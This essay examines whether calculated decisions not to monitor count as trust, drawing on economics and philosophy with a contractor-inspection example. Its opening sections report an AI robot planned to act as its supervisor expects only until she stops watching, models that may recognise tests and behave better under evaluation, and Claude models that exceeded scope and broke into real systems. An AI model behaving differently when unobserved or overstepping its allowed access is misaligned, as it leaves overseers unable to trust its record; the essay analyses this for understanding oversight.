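An agent that knows how its supervisor cuts back on checks can plan for it. Zahedi, Verma and colleagues (2023) design such a robot in *Trust-Aware Planning*. For each task, the robot can follow the plan its supervisor expects, which may be slow, or a more efficient plan that would surprise her. She watches less as her trust grows. If she sees a surprising plan, she may stop the robot and trust it less, but if she isn't watching, she learns only that the task got done, and her trust goes up.

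The robot chooses the policy with the lowest expected cost over many tasks. In a simulated Mars mission with four levels of trust, the best policy is to follow the plan the supervisor expects at the three lower levels and the efficient plan at the highest, where she watches only about a quarter of the time. The expected cost of this policy, starting from the lowest level of trust, is 179, compared with 416 for always following the plan she expects.

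Zahedi, Verma and colleagues tested a similar policy on 79 people, mostly engineering and computing students, who supervised a robot for ten rounds and could earn extra points by labelling images instead of watching. By the last round, average trust on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.74 with the trust-aware robot, 0.55 with one that picked plans at random and 0.39 with one that always took the efficient plan. A robot that always did what people expected gained trust even faster but was less efficient overall. The researchers excluded participants who had watched three rounds or fewer, the people most willing to rely on the robot from the start, so the figures describe fairly watchful supervisors.

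The policy closely resembles the exploiter's, since the robot behaves as expected until the supervisor looks away. It does no harm here because the efficient plan completes the task, and the supervisor would object only because her map is out of date. Zahedi, Verma and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the robot's model of the task is correct. If it might be wrong, they suggest penalising unobserved failures so that the robot doesn't build up more trust than it deserves. A supervisor who sees only the record can't tell whether her robot's shortcuts are harmless or dangerous.

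### Watched and unwatched conduct

Checking an agent less because it has a clean record makes sense only if its behaviour when watched is a guide to its behaviour when unwatched. That assumption is reasonable for a contractor who lacks skill, since he can't become competent just for an inspection, but it fails for one who can tell when an inspector is coming and changes his behaviour accordingly.

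Suppose the owner thinks there is a 90% chance that her contractor always complies and a 10% chance that he complies only in houses he knows she will inspect. Either kind of contractor would pass every inspection he knows about, so the 10% doesn't change however many of these she does. Trusting him is worth 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 5 to her, and an inspection he knows about is worth 8, because it makes him comply. She should therefore keep inspecting every house, and should stop only if the chance that he complies selectively were below 4%.

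An AI model's clean record on tests may only show that it recognised them as tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a security exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute, in which the company's model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether this was due to better training or to the models' awareness that they were being evaluated. Either would produce a cleaner record, so repeating the same tests can't settle the disagreement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed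 that report for the evaluation organisation METR in October 2026, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight, so it adds no independent evidence about how the models behave when they don't suspect a test.

An agent can also behave worse in tests than elsewhere, because it may take less care when it thinks nothing is real. In the four cases covered by Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the testers had told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. But a configuration error had connected the models to the internet, and they broke into real systems.

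The owner can get better evidence from checks the contractor doesn't recognise. Suppose he spots nine inspections in ten beforehand and uses thin cable when he misses one. About ten clean inspections would then bring the 10% chance down to 4%. If he spots 99 in 100, she needs almost a hundred for the same drop. She can avoid the problem by choosing which houses to inspect only after he has finished the wiring, since he then can't adjust his work to her choice. This works for cable because it stays where he put it, but not for conduct that leaves no trace, such as smoking near the gas pipe.

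## Whether a calculated decision not to check is trust

An owner who gives her contractor a 0.97 chance of complying does better to skip the inspection, because it would cost her 2 and save her only 1.2 on average. Many people would say that she trusts him if she skips it. But she would have sent the inspector if he had charged 1, and it seems odd to say that she trusts the contractor when a lower fee would have changed her decision without changing her opinion of him.

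### Four definitions and three hard cases

In 1988 the sociologist Diego Gambetta defined trust as a probability. On his definition, we trust someone when we think he is likely enough to do something helpful, or at least harmless, for us to consider cooperating with him (quoted in Cohen 2014, *Genuine, non-calculative trust with calculative antecedents*). Coleman treated trust as the act of betting on someone who may not comply.

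Frederiksen (2017), in *Trust*, reports that the political scientist Russell Hardin objected that Coleman had failed to distinguish between trusting a person, that person's trustworthiness, and the act of entrusting something to him. Hardin himself treats trust as a belief about the other person's reasons. Cook, in *Trust in Society*, describes his account as one of "encapsulated interest", in which A trusts B to do X if A believes that B has some reason to take A's interests into account. B may be fond of A or simply want to keep the relationship going.

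According to Frederiksen, the sociologist Niklas Luhmann thought the function of trust was to spare people the work of investigating and calculating risks. Perret and colleagues built their simulations on this idea and on the philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo's notion of e-trust, in which more trust means less effort spent on supervision. They treat trust as monitoring a partner less after it has behaved well for a while.

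Three cases count as trust under some of these definitions but not others. In the first, a tenant thinks there is only a 0.3 chance that the wiring in her new house is sound, but she is not allowed to open the walls and has nowhere else to live. In the second, a woman relies on the figures in a friend's report but reads it through for typing errors, because he makes a lot of them. In the third, an owner announces that she will inspect a random 21% of houses, and this makes a contractor who would otherwise cheat comply in all of them.

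| Trust as | Tenant who can't check | Friend who mistypes | Owner with random inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| A high enough probability | No trust | Trust in the figures, not the typing | Full trust |
| A risky act | Trust | Trust in the figures, not the typing | Trust, though she risks almost nothing |
| A belief about the agent's reasons | No trust | Trust in the figures, not the typing | No trust |
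| Less monitoring | Trust, if only the amount counts | Less trust than if she hadn't read it | Trust in about four houses out of five |

The tenant is a problem for Coleman. If sleeping outdoors is worth −30 to her, moving in is a good bet whenever the chance of sound wiring is above 0.2, yet she may still think the contractor was a crook. Perret and colleagues can exclude her as a case of trust because she never had any monitoring to cut. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* quotes the economist Partha Dasgupta's remark that trust matters before one can monitor what others do. That is compatible with denying that the tenant trusts anyone, since she can need trust without having it.

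The case of the friend is less difficult, as long as we say what the trust is about. Hardin insisted on this, and Guinnane (2005), in *Trust*, gives the example of trusting a friend with $100 but not with $1,000. The monitoring measure handles this case worst, because an hour of reading counts the same whether the reader is looking for misplaced commas or invented figures.

The random inspections are the hardest case. By Gambetta's definition, the owner fully trusts a man she believes would cheat her at the first safe opportunity. The trusting strategy in the simulations typically checks one round in four, so by the monitoring measure, an owner who thinks her contractor is greedy and checks 21% of his houses is slightly more trusting than that strategy. Hardin's account separates trust from legal and regulatory control, so it gives the more natural answer that she doesn't trust him. He complies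 to avoid a penalty, and her interests don't matter to him.

But Hardin's account has its own counterexample. The encyclopedia describes an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he wants them around to fantasise about. He has a reason to keep the relationship going, and so to serve most of their interests, but they wouldn't call him trustworthy if they knew his reason.

Perret and colleagues chose a behavioural measure because nobody can reliably read the internal states of a person or a large language model. This is a good reason to use it in a simulation, where the researchers know why each strategy stops checking. With real people, a low rate of checking could also come from laziness, despair or a well-designed penalty.

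### Williamson's argument

The economist Oliver Williamson thought that the word should mostly disappear from economics. In outline, the argument of Williamson (1993), in *Calculativeness, Trust, and Economic Organization*, runs as follows:

1. People in business calculate. They know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, take precautions that are worth the expense, go ahead only if they expect to gain, and pick the partner who offers the largest gain.
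2. If this calculation explains why one person relied on another, saying that she trusted him adds nothing.
3. The word also misleads, because it suggests that something other than calculation was at work.
4. Real trust means no monitoring, a readiness to forgive, and treating the relationship as all or nothing, and calculation is incompatible with these.
5. We should therefore keep "trust" for relations between family, friends and lovers.

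Coleman described a London bank's decision to lend a shipowner £200,000 over the telephone as trust. Williamson replied that the bank lent the money because it knew the shipowner best and had the best prospect of his future business, and that calling this trust adds nothing to the explanation. He also worried that if economists describe hard bargaining in friendly language, only naive people will believe the description, and cynics will take advantage of them.

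Guinnane agrees and reduces the useful part of trust to two older ideas: information about the other party and the ability to punish him. An American bank may lend in both Germany and Russia, even if its managers think Russians much less trustworthy, because they care only whether they can structure and secure each loan so that the bank is repaid. In this account, a reputation works like a bond, because a partner who cheats loses later business.

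The first premise is open to question. Cohen points out that Williamson never calculated the bank's expected return, so the claim that calculation explains the loan is an assumption about method, not a finding. The sociologist Lucien Karpik argues that calculation in this sense requires a shared way of measuring things and a shared view of the facts, and that Williamson mistakes judgement for calculation. The bank manager, who described his decision as an equation with one unknown, seems to have used judgement where the formula requires a number.

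Castelfranchi and Falcone concede the second premise if trust is only a probability, but deny that it is only that. In their model, the degree of trust in a person is a product:

degree of trust = opportunity × ability × willingness

Each factor is the strength of a belief, and the factors are assumed to be independent. Suppose one contractor is certain to be able to do the work but has a 0.9 chance of being willing, while another is certain to be willing but has a 0.9 chance of being able. If nothing else could prevent the work, the owner's p is 0.9 for both, but she should use incentives with the first and training with the second. This is a good argument against relying on a single number, but it doesn't show that economists need the word "trust", because Guinnane could accept it and treat both factors as information.

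In *On the Uses of "Trust"* (1993), the legal scholar Richard Craswell questioned the exception for family and friends. An outside analyst can model people as if they calculated, whatever they actually think. Craswell noted that the same analysis could cover a married couple whose actions always happened to match those of calculating people. It seems wrong, though, for the couple themselves to think about their marriage that way. If so, premise 5 draws the line in the wrong place. It should separate how people see their own conduct from how an observer explains it, and both descriptions can apply to a bank as well as to a marriage. Heim, in the master's thesis *How much Trust can Economists Cope with?*, reads Williamson's published reply as broadly agreeing with Craswell.

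Craswell also worried about "spillover", in which people who calculate all day lose the ability to stop at home. Cohen raises the opposite danger, that people who believe business allows only calculation may lose the chance to trust anyone there.

Cohen's main reply, which is to premise 4, separates the reasons for trusting from what trusting consists of. On this view, A trusts B to do something when A relies on B's commitment to do it, and gives up monitoring and any means of forcing B to comply. A firm might decide to skip a contract because lawyers are expensive and the supplier has always delivered on time. It trusts the supplier for calculated reasons if it then relies on his promise, but it is only making a bet if it relies solely on his need for the profit. The two transactions look identical from outside because they differ in the psychology of the person relying.

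By this test, the owner who skips the inspection at p = 0.97 may or may not trust her contractor, depending on whether his promise matters to her. The owner who inspects at random doesn't trust hers. Williamson could object that if the figures alone would have persuaded the first owner to skip the inspection, the promise plays no part in her decision. Cohen answers that someone who gives up control remains exposed if the other party's incentives change, and can be willing to rely on the promise in that case, even if it never arises. This seems right, and it means that premise 4 fails and that trust is very hard to observe.

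James (2014), in *You can have your trust and calculativeness, too*, argues that a calculating person can still be open to betrayal when she faces uncertainty, where she doesn't know the odds, and not just risk, where she does. Reich-Graefe (2014), in *Calculative trust*, holds that trust is inescapably calculative, which would make "calculative trust", the phrase Williamson called a contradiction, closer to a tautology. Management researchers have mostly kept using the phrase despite Williamson's objection. *Calculative Trust and Interfirm Contracts*, for example, uses it for trust that grows from an expectation of future gains.

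### Betrayal and not looking

Philosophers have a different argument for a similar conclusion, that someone who maximises expected utility doesn't trust. Trust, unlike mere reliance, can be betrayed, and part of trusting someone is not looking for evidence that he will fail. An expected-utility maximiser would look whenever looking took little enough effort.

The idea about betrayal comes from the philosopher Annette Baier. Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* illustrates it with a lecturer who notices that a colleague walks past the door at five to noon every day and starts using this as a signal to go and teach. If the colleague doesn't appear one day, the lecturer is disappointed but has no grounds for complaint. If the colleague had promised to knock and forgotten, the lecturer could feel betrayed.

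Under this distinction, people who calculate can still trust. If the contractor uses thin cable after agreeing to follow the plan, he wrongs the owner, even if she had put the chance of this at exactly 3%. But some people who rely on control don't count as trusting, since according to the encyclopedia's article, we don't trust those who could only disappoint us.

Betrayal isn't a perfect test of trust either. Parents sometimes lend a teenager the car, even though they think he may well misuse it, because they hope this will make him more responsible. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust. If he dents the car, disappointment might be more fitting than a sense of betrayal. Conversely, Nguyen observes that climbers talk of being betrayed by a rope, though a rope can't make promises.

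Nguyen uses such cases to defend the claim that to trust something, in one important sense, is to rely on it without asking whether it will hold. A walker crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes has to rely on the ground, but tests it at each step. On a pavement, the same walker doesn't think about the ground. The tenant who lies awake worrying about her wiring is like the walker in the field, because she relies on something she doesn't trust, even though she doesn't check it.

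Nguyen's account allows for trust that begins with a calculation. It treats trust as a general disposition not to question, which comes in degrees, survives an occasional doubt, and can result from deliberation. A climber can examine an old rope, decide that it is sound, and then climb without questioning it again. An owner who works out once that inspections aren't worth the fee, and then stops thinking about them, could trust in the same way.

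A person who maximises expected utility can have reason to stop considering whether to check. At p = 0.99 an inspection is worth 0.4 to the owner, so she should accept an offer of one at 0.3 and gain 0.1. But if considering each offer takes attention worth 0.2 to her, she does better to ignore such offers altogether. The third premise is therefore true of someone who can consider offers without any loss, but for everyone else expected utility can recommend the unquestioning attitude. Nguyen also defends this attitude as a reasonable strategy for people with limited minds.

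Choosing to trust on these grounds has two difficulties. An owner who no longer asks questions may miss a sign that the contractor has changed. She may also be unable to trust him by choice, even though she can decide not to send the inspector. The encyclopedia's article suggests that people perhaps can't will themselves to trust without evidence that the other person is trustworthy.

Some trust may also come before any calculation. Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, describes a basic stance of trust towards people, objects and our own senses that precedes the ability to form justified beliefs. If that is right, even a suspicious owner trusts her eyes when she reads the inspector's report.

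### When trust changes the odds

In 1995 the philosopher Philip Pettit described how trusting someone can itself lead them to comply. People want others to think well of them. An owner who openly relies on her contractor shows that she thinks well of him, and he then has a reason to comply, because he would lose her good opinion if he cheated. This can work even if he isn't honest to begin with, as long as he cares what she thinks.

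An expected-utility maximiser can have a reason not to look, because relying on an agent can make him more likely to comply. The arithmetic is the same as for a contractor who resents inspections, but here the owner gains by showing confidence. If the agent complies with probability 0.9 when she inspects and 0.99 when she relies on him, relying on him is worth 9.5 and even a free inspection is worth only 9, so she should refuse it. The argument that she would look whenever looking is cheap enough therefore fails in this case.

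The case for inspecting fails only if the contractor would know that the owner had looked. If he believes she relies on him and complies 99% of the time, a secret inspection would be worth 0.4 to her before the fee. A pure calculator would praise his honesty and still have his work secretly inspected if the fee were lower than that. This is the best reason for thinking that such a person doesn't trust, and neither Pettit's mechanism nor the attention that checking takes removes it entirely. An owner who would find spying on him distasteful, and counts this as a loss, might turn down the secret inspection. She would still be maximising expected utility, but with different utilities.

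The mechanism may also depend on the contractor not realising why the owner trusts him. McLeod (2015), in *Notes to Trust*, gives the objection that people who recognise the trust as "a cunning attempt" to steer them will refuse to live up to it. If the owner's confidence is only a technique, she must hide her reasons, and the 0.99 could fall back to 0.9 or lower if he discovers them. Sincere trust avoids this risk because it has no hidden motive. It isn't clear how often people react this way, though. A teenager surely knows why his parents are lending him the car, and their trust may work anyway.

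### Control as a substitute and a support

Williamson, Cohen and Nguyen all contrast trust with monitoring. The management scholar Roger Mayer and colleagues, whose definition is influential in human–robot research, described trust as a willingness to be vulnerable "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control" the other party. Razin and Feigh note that later robotics researchers have often dropped this clause.

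In later work, as Razin and Feigh summarise it, Castelfranchi and Falcone keep both views by distinguishing two kinds of trust. Strict trust in a person is the opposite of control. Broad trust is confidence that the whole arrangement, including laws, contracts and norms, will work, and control can increase this confidence. The owner who uses random inspections has little strict trust in her contractor but a great deal of broad trust that the houses will have sound wiring.

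In the earlier paper, Castelfranchi and Falcone describe how safe circumstances and trust in the contractor himself make up for each other. If the owner can't inspect, a cut-off switch that reduced her loss from 40 to 10 would lower the chance of compliance she needs from 0.8 to 0.5. Conversely, if she is very sure of him, she can accept a job with fewer safeguards.

Control can also help trust to develop. The sociologist Carol Heimer, whose chapter Cook summarises, argues that contracts and insurance arise from distrust but limit what people can lose, so strangers can take small risks and learn about each other. An owner who would not hire an unknown contractor on his word alone can hire him if an inspector checks the work. What she learns may be limited, since he may behave well only when he expects an inspection, and some people react badly to control. Control is therefore more useful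 for making a first job possible than for finding out whether she can later do without it.

With machines, much of the broad trust goes to people. Razin and Feigh describe a network that includes the company selling a robot, its engineers and the laws that govern them. They also report that drivers expected self-driving cars to follow the same rules and norms as human drivers, but rated the two differently on performance. Someone who lets such a car drive unsupervised may be relying mostly on a regulator.

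### What depends on the answer

Suppose two owners each put their contractor's chance of complying at 0.97 and skip the inspection. One has calculated the expected payoffs, while the other feels sure of her contractor because they are old friends. If both are right about the 0.97 and nothing else differs, each gets an average of 8.5 per house. Whether only the second owner trusts her contractor then depends on what we mean by "trust".

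The reasons behind the 0.97 matter to the decision because they determine how it would change if circumstances did. One contractor may comply because he is honest and another because he fears the licensing board's inspectors. If the board closes, the first will probably carry on as before, while the second will start using thin cable, and hiring him unchecked will be worth −40. Hardin's definition draws the owner's attention to this difference and Gambetta's doesn't, but under either she could account for it by asking how p would change without the board.

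The owner's reasons for not checking matter to a contractor who can detect them and cares about them, as in Pettit's mechanism, but not to one who weighs only his own payoffs. How she thinks after deciding matters too. If she keeps questioning her decision, she uses up attention but may notice that the old figure no longer holds, whereas an owner who has put it out of mind will probably need a more obvious sign, such as a smell of burning, to notice.
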